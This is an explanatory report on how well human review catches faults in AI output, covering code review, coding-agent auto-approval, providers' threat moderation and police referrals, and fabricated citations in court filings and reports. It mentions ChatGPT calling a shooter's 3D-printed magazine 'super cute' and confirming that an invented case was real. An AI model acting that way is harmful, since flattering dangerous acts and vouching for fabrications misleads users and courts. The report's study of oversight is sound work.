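Software developers leave a fuller record of review than clinicians do. To change a program, a developer submits a pull request, a set of proposed changes that a colleague can comment on, approve or reject before anyone merges it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers an analysis of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers at one company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

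Output per developer had nearly doubled by April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Total volume had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, but the number of people reviewing had grown to only 1.5 times. Reviewing load had outgrown capacity, a risk identified in theory, and the company responded mainly by giving automated tools more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

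The table applies these shares to a company that starts with 100 pull requests and ends with 310. The counts are approximate and assume that the starting shares still held in early 2025.

| Human review | Share at start | Share at end | Number at start | Number at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39% | 21% | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50% | 47% | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 11 | 99 |

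People reviewed more code than before, but the amount that no person reviewed grew ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reviewers may approve good code without comment after reading it carefully, so the increase in silent approvals does not by itself show that review became nominal. The company's records suggest that limited reviewer time is a better explanation for the increase than AI-written code needing fewer comments. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those written by AI drew about 9% more human comments. They also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging.

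The company's usual quality measures did not worsen. The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues regard the first measure as weak evidence, since a more lenient review process will keep letting work through whatever its quality. Reversals are more informative because they happen after merging. But developers reverse a change only when they have noticed a fault and can easily undo it, so the measure misses undiscovered security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they do not rule out slower damage.

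Results from one company with unlimited AI budgets may not apply elsewhere, and data from public code are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with it. By June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with detectable AI use and 46% for the rest. Longer pull requests would lower the number of comments per thousand lines even if reviewers wrote as many comments on each pull request.

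*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by a person working with AI closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' pull requests merge faster than people's, although pull requests from four of the five agents studied receive more comments.

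These results conflict less than they seem, because the studies count different things. An agent that submits work under its own account is easy to recognise, and a project can decide to check everything it sends. When developers submit AI-generated work under their own names, colleagues may not know that AI was used. The study that found a falling no-review rate also averages by project, so a small project counts as much as a large one. A company that wants to know how much of its code people examine should count code rather than average across projects, and should include code that developers wrote with AI but submitted as their own.

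### Users who stop approving each step

A coding agent may ask for approval many times before there is a pull request to review. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the controls in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the agent can read files without asking but needs the user's explicit approval to edit them or run commands, and the user can stop it at any time. Users can also turn on automatic approval, in which case they monitor the agent as it works instead of reviewing each edit or command beforehand.

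In February 2026, Anthropic published figures on how often users approve everything automatically and how often they interrupt. New users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that this share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions, and that interruptions also rise, from about 5% of turns for new users to about 9% for experienced ones.

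Experienced users may supervise more efficiently, letting harmless steps run without approval and intervening when something looks wrong. The figures fit this explanation, but interruptions could also rise without better supervision. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad command, while a user on automatic approval can only interrupt, so some interruptions replace refusals. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more errors. If errors tripled while interruptions less than doubled, users would be catching a smaller share of errors despite intervening more.

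In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted by The Greek Courier, Anthropic acknowledges that manual approval is the default, so some of the change in automatic approval with experience may come from users adjusting the settings to their taste. The data on automatic approval cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those who reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged nearly five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, so experience may not explain all of the difference between them and new users.

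### How to read an approval rate

The physicians in the dictation study eventually signed every note, so the approval rate was 100%, but 7.8% of the signed notes had a clinically significant error. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, can result from either good outputs or nominal review. If a reviewer rejects 5% of outputs at random, the approval rate is 95% whether the model is almost perfect or wrong half the time.

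A low approval rate is no easier to interpret than a high one. Clinicians who leave 80% of drafts unused may be strict, or they may prefer their own words. The Caddy calculation showed that the same approval rate can occur with very different error rates. To narrow the range, an organisation has to re-review some of the outputs.

The most direct method is to audit samples of both approved and rejected outputs, using auditors who do not know what the reviewer decided. An audit of released outputs alone would not show how many faults the reviewers removed. The table shows two invented teams that each approved 9,500 of 10,000 outputs.

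| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs among 300 approved ones | 6 | 15 |
| Faulty outputs among 100 rejected ones | 60 | 5 |
| Estimated faults before review | 490 | 500 |
| Estimated hit rate | 61% | 5% |
| Estimated share of sound outputs rejected | 2% | 5% |

Both teams received work of about the same quality and approved the same share of it. Team A's rejections fell mostly on faulty outputs, whereas Team B's were about as accurate as random rejections. The estimate for Team A is rough because it is based on only six faults in 300. Its hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%, but even 40% is far above Team B's.

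When reviewers edit outputs instead of rejecting them, auditors should grade the original draft and the final version separately. This would show how many edits fixed a mistake, how many changed only the style and how many introduced a new mistake. Separate grading would also solve the problem of disagreements like the Dartmouth clinicians', because an auditor can accept two different replies as sound.

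Timing data are easier to collect. Besides looking for very short intervals, as Ochsner does, an organisation can check whether reviewers spend longer on long or risky outputs than on short, harmless ones. With a coding agent, for instance, it could use the log to compare how quickly users approve a command that deletes files and one that lists them. Long review times are weaker evidence than short ones, because a reviewer can read slowly and still miss the fault, or leave the window open while away.

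The company that He and colleagues studied already merges about a third of its pull requests without human review. A company like it could choose at random which of the pull requests it considers low-risk a person reviews, then compare reversals, incidents and security faults in the two groups over the following months. Without random selection, reviewers pick the changes that worry them, so reviewed code could look worse than unreviewed code even if the review was useful.

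## How AI providers' staff review what people do with chatbots

Clinicians, welfare advisers and software developers check what a model produces, while a provider's staff also check what users do with it. They decide whether a user may keep an account and whether to alert the police. If they miss a real threat, someone may get hurt, but a false alarm may send officers to the home of a person who was writing a crime story.

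### From a flag to a police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company enforces its rules for ChatGPT, which restrict uses such as threats, harassment, terrorism and weapons development. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash matching, which compares a file with the digital fingerprints of known files. When these systems flag a conversation or an account, a trained reviewer reads it in context. The reviewer considers the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time, because a question about knives may be more concerning if it follows a week of messages about a former partner.

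The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, ban the user or escalate it. A ban can extend to the user's other accounts, and the user can appeal. If a case shows signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further using structured criteria. They notify law enforcement when they find "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Brian Fishman, OpenAI's head of strategic risks policy, told a British public inquiry in November 2026 that experts on the legal team make the judgement calls, according to Head Topics' *Southport Inquiry*.

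OpenAI handles possible self-harm differently. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. ChatGPT directs these users to helplines. If a teenager has linked their account to a parent's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its systems and reviewers detect possible acute distress. Parents also receive notices when a linked account breaks the rules on violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

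Anthropic also refers some users to the police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports two referrals within six weeks, one of them after a user in San Francisco allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Claude cannot make such a report, so staff decide. Brinsa found no published threshold for either referral. Judging a threat against the chief executive is also unusual because the staff who decide whether to call the police work for the person threatened.

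OpenAI has at least published its threshold, but neither of its posts states how many reviewers it employs (the 2025 post mentions only "a small team"), how often they are wrong or how long a decision takes. OpenAI also reports every year on its services in the European Union, as its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* shows, but general moderation figures would not show how well staff judge threats of violence.

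### Why staff see only flagged conversations

In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025). If each user had one conversation a week and each conversation took a minute to read, reading them all would take about 330,000 full-time staff. Strangers would also see everything people told a chatbot. Providers therefore use software to select which conversations staff see. Most of the selected conversations are likely to be harmless, because real threats are rare.

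Suppose that users have one million conversations, of which 10 contain a real threat. A filter catches 90% of the threats and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers receive nine real threats and about 1,000 harmless conversations, or 1,009 cases in all, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is right. In general, if a share r of conversations are real threats, and the filter flags a share s of those and a share w of the others, the share of flagged cases that are real is

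rs / (rs + (1 − r)w).

The next table compares this filter with a stricter and a more lenient one. The numbers are illustrative, and the hours assume ten minutes per case.

| Filter | Real threats flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real | Reviewer hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 50%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 18 |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
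| Catches 99%, wrongly flags 1% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,668 |

The third filter finds about one more threat than the second and takes 1,500 more hours. Reviewers can't catch a threat that the filter misses, and appeals won't reveal it, because only people the provider has acted against have a reason to appeal.

Human review then has to remove nearly all of the false flags. Suppose the reviewers who get the 1,009 cases refer 80% of the real threats and only 1% of the harmless conversations to the police. They would do far better than the physicians who edited faulty drafts, but they would still refer about seven real threats and ten harmless people, so more than half of their referrals would be mistakes.

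Real threats may well be rarer than 10 in a million. If only one conversation in ten million contained a real threat, the filter would still flag about 1,000 harmless conversations per million, and only one flag in 11,000 would be right. A reviewer who handled 40 cases a day would go more than a working year between real threats. Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, and the same is probably true of threats.

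### The account that OpenAI banned in June 2025

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and brother at home, then six people at the local secondary school, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI staff had read her conversations with ChatGPT and decided not to tell the police.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and reviewers considered whether it broke the rules and whether to refer it. They banned it, but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met the threshold for a referral.

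The Wall Street Journal had revealed the ban five days earlier, citing anonymous sources. According to Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, the Journal reported that the user had described scenarios of gun violence and that about a dozen employees debated whether to call the police. Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago* adds that the user described these scenarios over several days, that some employees urged the company to notify the Canadian authorities, and that its leaders decided against it.

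The standard at the time required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. Someone who describes a shooting but names no place or date can seem dangerous and still not meet the requirement of imminence. The police had visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. This information might have changed the assessment, but OpenAI's reviewers presumably did not have it. The police did not know about the conversations.

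The ban did not stop her from using ChatGPT. O'Leary acknowledged that the shooter had a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) draws on material from her chat history between June 2025 and February 2026, in which she discussed building and using firearms, homemade explosives and fantasies of mass shootings. In September she uploaded a photo of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and ChatGPT called it "super cute".

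Since OpenAI had closed her first account in June, she must have sent the photo from another. A reviewer who saw it alongside the June conversations would have had evidence the June reviewers apparently lacked, that she was acquiring the means for an attack. OpenAI's failure to recognise a returning user may therefore have mattered as much as its decision not to refer the first account.

OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a case can now qualify even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that experts had helped to refine the criteria "several months" before the letter, and that OpenAI would refer the June account if it discovered the account today. She did not mention a review of earlier bans under the new criteria. If the new criteria were in force before the attack, reviewing the June 2025 bans again might have brought this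 case to the police in time. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds used by the automated filters.

The people who said OpenAI would refer the account to the police today already knew how the case ended. Judging the new criteria fairly requires knowing how many other users OpenAI banned for similar conversations that month, how many of them it would also refer to the police under the new criteria, and how many ever hurt anyone.

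Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police (Futurism, *Too Little, Too Late*). On 21 September, British Columbia and the local school board sued him and the company. The claims rest on California law and on a duty to warn that no court has yet applied to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). California courts have long imposed a similar duty on psychotherapists, but unlike a therapist, who knows the patient, a reviewer at OpenAI may have only a few pages of text and no way to ask questions.

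### Should providers refer more people?

The Tumbler Ridge case gives people who want earlier referral good evidence that staff can recognise danger and still take no action outside the company. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a partisan account by the law firm Edelson, stresses that some of the employees who reviewed the account wanted to contact the police. A call might not have prevented the attack, because the police already knew about the household and the attack was still eight months away. But the police could have compared the conversations with their own records.

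A Florida case is strong evidence of a referral working much as intended, because it does not depend on the chat alone. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Flags Former Goldman Sachs Analyst's ChatGPT Murder Threats* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged the man's threats to kill his ex-girlfriend and that a referral to the FBI led to his arrest. The FBI gave the county sheriff two months of the man's conversations, and an officer judged that they showed a pattern of planning rather than vague outbursts. The woman described jealous and controlling behaviour, and he was also suspected of stalking her with calls and messages. In August 2026 he pleaded guilty to all three charges and received eight years' probation, according to Telegrafi's Albanian-language report *Shkroi në ChatGPT planet për përdhunimin dhe vrasjen e ish-të dashurës*.

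The Southport Inquiry, which is examining how the authorities deal with people fixated on violence, also received a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases involving AI, in which over 70 people died. The list is a reason to pay closer attention to such use, but a provider could have referred someone only if its filter had flagged the conversations before the attack.

Critics began objecting to police referrals when OpenAI disclosed the practice in August 2025. Al-Sibai, a journalist at Futurism, described users' anger that the company was scanning conversations and might report them to the police. Briefly's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* summarises the practical objections. Armed police can make a mental health crisis worse, and earlier that year officers had killed a man who was in one. Responders also need the user's location, which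 raises the question of how OpenAI gets it. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT privacy questioned as OpenAI confirms police access in extreme cases* adds the danger of swatting, in which someone makes a false report to send armed police to an innocent person's home. A user could try this by typing threats in another person's name.

A Brazilian case lends some support to these worries. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI passed information about a 36-year-old farmer to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies.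 If so, they could not see whether the chatbot had treated the exchange as fiction or encouraged him. The referral may still have prevented a murder, and OpenAI cites the case as a success.

Fear of being reported could also keep people from seeking help. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If worry about the police kept even 1% of them from talking, that would be 12,000 people a week. The AZB's *AI Chatbot Crime Confessions Raise Questions Over Privacy and Legal Responsibility* mentions an Australian study that found children may be more comfortable reporting sexual abuse to a chatbot than to a responsible adult. These figures indicate how many people could be affected, but showing that anyone has stopped talking would require comparing such conversations before and after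 users learned about the referrals. OpenAI's policy of not referring self-harm cases should reduce the danger if users know about it.

The police can also handle only so many referrals. LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears* reports that YouTube's head of UK public policy told the Southport Inquiry the authorities would be "inundated" if the company referred all the hate speech it removes. That is a sound argument against referring everything, but few people want chatbot providers to do so. It is harder to decide what to do about alarming conversations without a clear plan, like those of June 2025.

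In the earlier example, if the reviewers lowered their threshold enough to refer 90% of the real threats instead of 80%, signal detection theory implies that their false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 3%. They would refer about one more real threat and 20 more harmless people. Whether that is acceptable depends largely on what the police do next. Quietly checking 20 harmless people against existing records is justified if it helps find someone like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, but 20 armed visits could get someone killed. A provider should therefore agree with the police on how they will treat uncertain cases before it lowers its threshold.

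### What 200 referrals can prove

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, and claimed that they were helping to disrupt violent plots. That is roughly one referral for every four million weekly users, based on the user count from a year earlier. The figure is reasonable evidence that OpenAI uses its referral procedure. Rijo points out that the company did not say how many referrals led to arrests, which countries received them or how the total compared with earlier quarters. If OpenAI's reviewers were like the illustrative ones, who refer seven real threats for every ten harmless people, about 80 of 200 referrals would be right, but the count is equally compatible with nearly all of them being right. It also does not measure how many threats the filter or the reviewers missed.

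Other published counts measure different things. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 28 emergency requests that authorities made to the company between January and June 2026. OpenAI doesn't always supply data in response. It did so for one of ten emergency requests in the previous half-year, according to its *Report on Government Requests for User Data*. The *Trust & transparency* page also lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation. US law requires providers to report apparent child abuse material, so staff don't have to decide whether harm is imminent, and the large total shows little about how they judge threats.

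A company's admissions of failure are more persuasive than its claims of success, because it has little reason to invent failures. O'Leary's statement about the second account is good evidence that OpenAI's detection of returning users failed at least once. Published standards are also useful, because a court or a journalist can compare them with what staff did in a particular case.

Outsiders can also test parts of the process. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI published figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, including that nearly half of the conversations with a break reminder led to a break or ended within five minutes. The same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media reported on more than a dozen test accounts that had discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parents often received alerts late or not at all, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes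 a day*. OpenAI objected that alerts can take hours to become active after parent and teen accounts are linked. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Tests on so few accounts cannot establish how often alerts fail, but they can reveal failures that the figures OpenAI chooses to publish would not.

Nobody without access to OpenAI's review queue can safely test police referrals this way, because a convincing fake threat might send police to someone's home. OpenAI, or an auditor with access to the queue, could plant fake threats and stop them before they are referred to the police. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing even the number of accounts it bans.

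## Case reports of errors that passed human review

Providers' reviewers mostly work out of public view. But when fabricated references reach a court or a government website, the judgments and official letters that follow often show who was supposed to check the text, what that person could see and what they did.

### Reading for style

In the best-known case, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight, and Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim as filed too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz researched and wrote the reply using ChatGPT, which invented several of the decisions he cited. Schwartz could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the reply.

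LoDuca read the document before signing it. He was "basically looking for a flow" and for serious grammatical errors, according to the June 2023 sanctions order in *Mata v. Avianca* from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York. He opened none of the cited decisions because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, although he knew that Schwartz did not practise federal law. Reading for style rarely catches invented citations because they look like real ones.

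Avianca's lawyers told the court two weeks later that they could not find most of the cases. LoDuca forwarded their brief to Schwartz without reading it. When the judge demanded copies of the decisions, LoDuca and Schwartz filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One began as a claim over a man's death and then became a claim by a different man, who had been refused boarding by an airline. Schwartz had looked for the full text of that decision and not found it. At some point he also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real and got the reply that it was.

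The court ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint $5,000 penalty and to write to their client and to the judges named on the fake decisions. The penalty was partly for what the lawyers did after the check had failed, since the judge said the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

### Relying on someone else's research

*Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a High Court of Justice judgment, covers two English cases that show what can happen when the person who files a document assumes that someone else has checked it. In one, Hamad Al-Haroun, a businessman, was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He did legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used it in a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations in the papers before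 the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist. One of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

A barrister had seen the papers and advised against making the application, but apparently did not mention the fake citations. He was judging whether the application could succeed, which does not require looking up every case. The judge noticed the problem, and her assistant compiled a list of the false and misused authorities.

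In the other case, Frederick Ayinde had asked the London Borough of Haringey for temporary housing. A trainee barrister drafted his claim, which cited five cases that do not exist and said the council was required to do something the law only allows it to do. Haringey Law Centre, the charity representing him, did not normally check barristers' citations, because its staff had not considered that a barrister might cite a fake case. One of the fake cases had the reference number of a real dispute about a charity's business rates, so a checker who confirmed only that the number existed would have approved it.

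It is uncertain whether AI produced the fake citations in Ayinde. The barrister denied using it, though she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising it. The court said that either she had deliberately included fake citations or she had used AI and her denial was untrue, but it did not decide which.

The judges held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, even if someone else did the research. This is a professional duty, separate from the statutory duties to review AI outputs. They concluded that guidance alone had not worked, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures.

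### A warning that reached the wrong person

The law centre had a second chance to catch the errors when the council's solicitor wrote that he could not find the five cases. A paralegal at the centre asked the barrister for copies several times. The barrister eventually drafted a reply that dismissed the false citations as "cosmetic errors" and asked whether the paralegal or her supervising solicitor could review it. The supervising solicitor's review was nominal. He told the paralegal to change "me" and "I" to "we" and send the letter, although nobody at the centre had seen the cases it defended.

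Of the people in these cases, the paralegal comes closest to a reviewer without authority. She had received the warning and asked the right question, but only the solicitor and the barrister could decide to withdraw the citations. The court found that she was not at fault in any way, because she had passed everything on and followed her supervisor's instructions. An earlier judge had not known this and had seen only that the letter came from her. Without the internal emails, she might have taken some of the blame for a decision she did not make, much as Elish describes.

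The barrister and the law centre each had to pay the council £2,000, and the court referred the barrister and the solicitor to their regulators. The solicitor has since told his staff to check every citation that a barrister supplies. They could also adopt a rule that any filing with a citation nobody can find goes to a named senior lawyer, who must see the judgment or withdraw the citation by a set date.

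### A law firm with a checking policy

Unlike Haringey Law Centre, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had guidance requiring lawyers to verify AI-generated material rigorously, according to Legal Cheek. Yet a motion it filed in a New York bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Lawyers at an opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found the errors. The ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the list of corrections filled three pages.

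Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's letter to the judge, which described its AI policies and training as "designed to prevent exactly this situation" but admitted that the policies had not been followed. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype*, adds that a secondary review also failed. The second reviewer may have skipped the citations, looked only at the argument, or assumed that the first lawyer had checked them. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) paraphrases the firm as admitting that it "didn't properly review" the citations, which is consistent with all three explanations, though the remedy depends on which is correct.

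A commentary on Mondaq distinguishes a stated control, such as a policy, from the mechanism that carries it out and from evidence that the mechanism worked. Sullivan & Cromwell had a stated control. A law firm could add a mechanism by refusing to file any motion until someone has attached the full text of each cited decision, downloaded from an official source. The source matters because when the judge in *Mata* asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text from ChatGPT.

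After the errors were discovered, Sullivan & Cromwell reviewed all its filings in the case again and reported no others that it believed AI had caused, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026). This was the right response, since a filing with one fabricated citation is more likely to contain others. In a Californian case that the High Court of Justice summarises, lawyers corrected only the two citations that the judge had questioned and refiled the brief with many other fake citations still in it.

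### Deloitte's report and other official documents

In July 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte produced a 237-page final report on an Australian government computer system that helps enforce the conditions for welfare payments. In a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released, Deloitte said that staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten the summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. The team had been trained to check AI output against sources. According to the letter, a review corrected some errors but missed others.

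The errors included two books attributed to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she had not written, one of which the report cited on five pages. Chris Rudge, who researches welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the false references and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025). He knew the field well enough to find the titles suspicious, but a consultant checking the format of footnotes might not have noticed anything wrong. Deloitte's staff had given the tool a complete list of sources, so if the tool invented the books, someone without Rudge's expertise could have caught them by comparing that list with the finished references.

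Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that it learned of the errors from a journalist's enquiry. The department complained that Deloitte had never told it that AI had caused them, and asked the firm to refund the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte corrected the report and maintained that its findings were unaffected. This is plausible for findings based on the system's code, but the report also used a faulty citation of an article by Terry Carney to support design principles for the system. According to the journalist's enquiry, the article actually argued against excessive conditions on welfare, so the report may have misrepresented its argument as well as its title.

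Deloitte's explanations also changed. In its September letter, the firm described a review that missed some errors. In an October apology to the department, its chief executive accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). Both accounts can be true if someone reviewed the output less thoroughly than the firm's rules required. Deloitte had to refund part of its fee. In November, Fortune (2025) reported fabricated research in another Deloitte report, written for a government in Canada.

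Courts and tribunals have themselves issued rulings containing false references. Charlotin, a French lawyer who keeps a database of such decisions, lists a Georgia murder case in which the state's Supreme Court vacated a trial court's order in May 2026. The entry records two fabricated and two misrepresented authorities and attributes the AI use to both the prosecutor and the judge. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on four nonexistent decisions and a nonexistent scholarly work. False citations are especially dangerous in rulings because nobody checks a ruling after it is signed unless someone appeals.

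### An editor and an invented wedding

In May 2025 the magazine *Wired* published a feature about couples who married inside video games, by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. An editor had approved it, but the magazine later acknowledged that the story had not had a proper fact-check or a second edit by someone more senior. Editors became suspicious after publication, when the writer could not supply normal payment details. Two AI-detection tools rated the text as probably human, but a closer look at the story's details convinced the editors that it was an AI fabrication. Phoning one of the couples would have been a better check than testing for AI authorship, because a human writer can also invent a story.

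### Four causes and their remedies

The cases fall into four groups by cause, though Ayinde's belongs in three of them.

| Cause | Cases | A check that could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | Al-Haroun's solicitor; Haringey Law Centre before filing | Looking up each decision in a free official database |
| Nominal check | The law centre's reply to the council; possibly Sullivan & Cromwell and Deloitte | Seeing the cited source before signing |
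| Check of the wrong thing | LoDuca's reading for style; the AI-detection tools at *Wired* | Opening the decisions; contacting the people in the story |
| Reviewer without authority | The paralegal at the law centre | A rule that sends untraceable citations to a senior lawyer |

More time would probably not have helped LoDuca, because he might have spent it checking grammar. It might have helped the law centre, an overstretched charity with a very large caseload. More training is a doubtful remedy for Deloitte and Sullivan & Cromwell, since both already provided it. The most promising remedy for fabricated references is to specify which source the reviewer must open. This makes the reviewer less likely to check the wrong thing and creates a record that someone else can inspect.

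These errors came to light only after release. Opposing lawyers found those in *Mata*, Ayinde's claim and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, a judge found those in Al-Haroun's claim, and an academic found those in Deloitte's report. These cases don't show that internal reviewers are useless, because an error they catch in time seldom leads to a judgment or a news report. Successful reviews occasionally become known, as when an open-source maintainer rejected a malicious change that an AI agent had proposed in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026.

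### What the database counts

Charlotin's database contained about 712 cases in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the blog of the company Vaquill. The database tripled in a little over nine months, growing by about five cases a day.

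The database covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that a party had relied on content invented by AI, usually fake citations. With some exceptions, it leaves out cases where someone only alleged this. It is not meant to cover every fake citation or every use of AI in court. A fabrication that a judge ignores or never notices doesn't appear. An entry may involve one invented case or many.

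Most of the database's entries may not be failures of professional review. Among the 50 newest decisions in a copy from May 2026, 28 involved people representing themselves, who are often the only ones who could have checked a chatbot's answer before copying it into a court document. Another 18 involved lawyers, and the rest mostly concerned judges, a prosecutor and an arbitrator. If lawyers accounted for the same share of the whole database, they would be responsible for about 800 of the 2,184 cases.

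### The missing denominator

Even an exact count of lawyers' cases would not show how often their checks fail. Let N be the number of draft filings that contain fabricated material, h the share that lawyers catch before filing, and d the share of the remainder that a court discovers and writes about. The number of known cases is then

N × (1 − h) × d.

The database gives only the result of this multiplication, which is compatible with both excellent and very poor checking by lawyers. Suppose lawyers account for 800 cases and courts discover half of the fabrications that reach them. There must then have been 160,000 faulty drafts if lawyers catch 99% of them, but only 3,200 if they catch half.

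The growth of the database is ambiguous for the same reason. It could grow even if lawyers were checking more carefully than before, because more lawyers may be using AI, which raises N, or judges may have become more alert, which raises d. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem.

Case reports also over-represent errors that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can show within minutes that a cited court decision does not exist, and has a strong motive to do so. Nobody has the same motive to examine a hospital's letter to a patient, and a missing warning is much harder to prove than an invented case. The large number of legal examples is therefore poor evidence that lawyers check AI output less carefully than doctors do.

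These cases also provide no comparison between AI-assisted work and ordinary work. The High Court's summary of *Mata* gives the penalty as $5,000 for each of the two lawyers and for their firm, but the original order imposes a single $5,000 penalty on all three together. People make such mistakes without AI, and the mistakes rarely lead to a sanctions hearing.

A court could audit a random sample of AI-assisted filings from a group of law firms, while the firms log each fabrication their lawyers remove before filing. Together, the audit and the logs could provide much of the missing data.

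## Ethical hacking before and after release

An organisation can ask people to try to make its system fail, instead of waiting for an opposing lawyer or an academic to find a failure. This practice, called ethical hacking or red teaming, can start before release and continue afterwards.

### Organising an exercise

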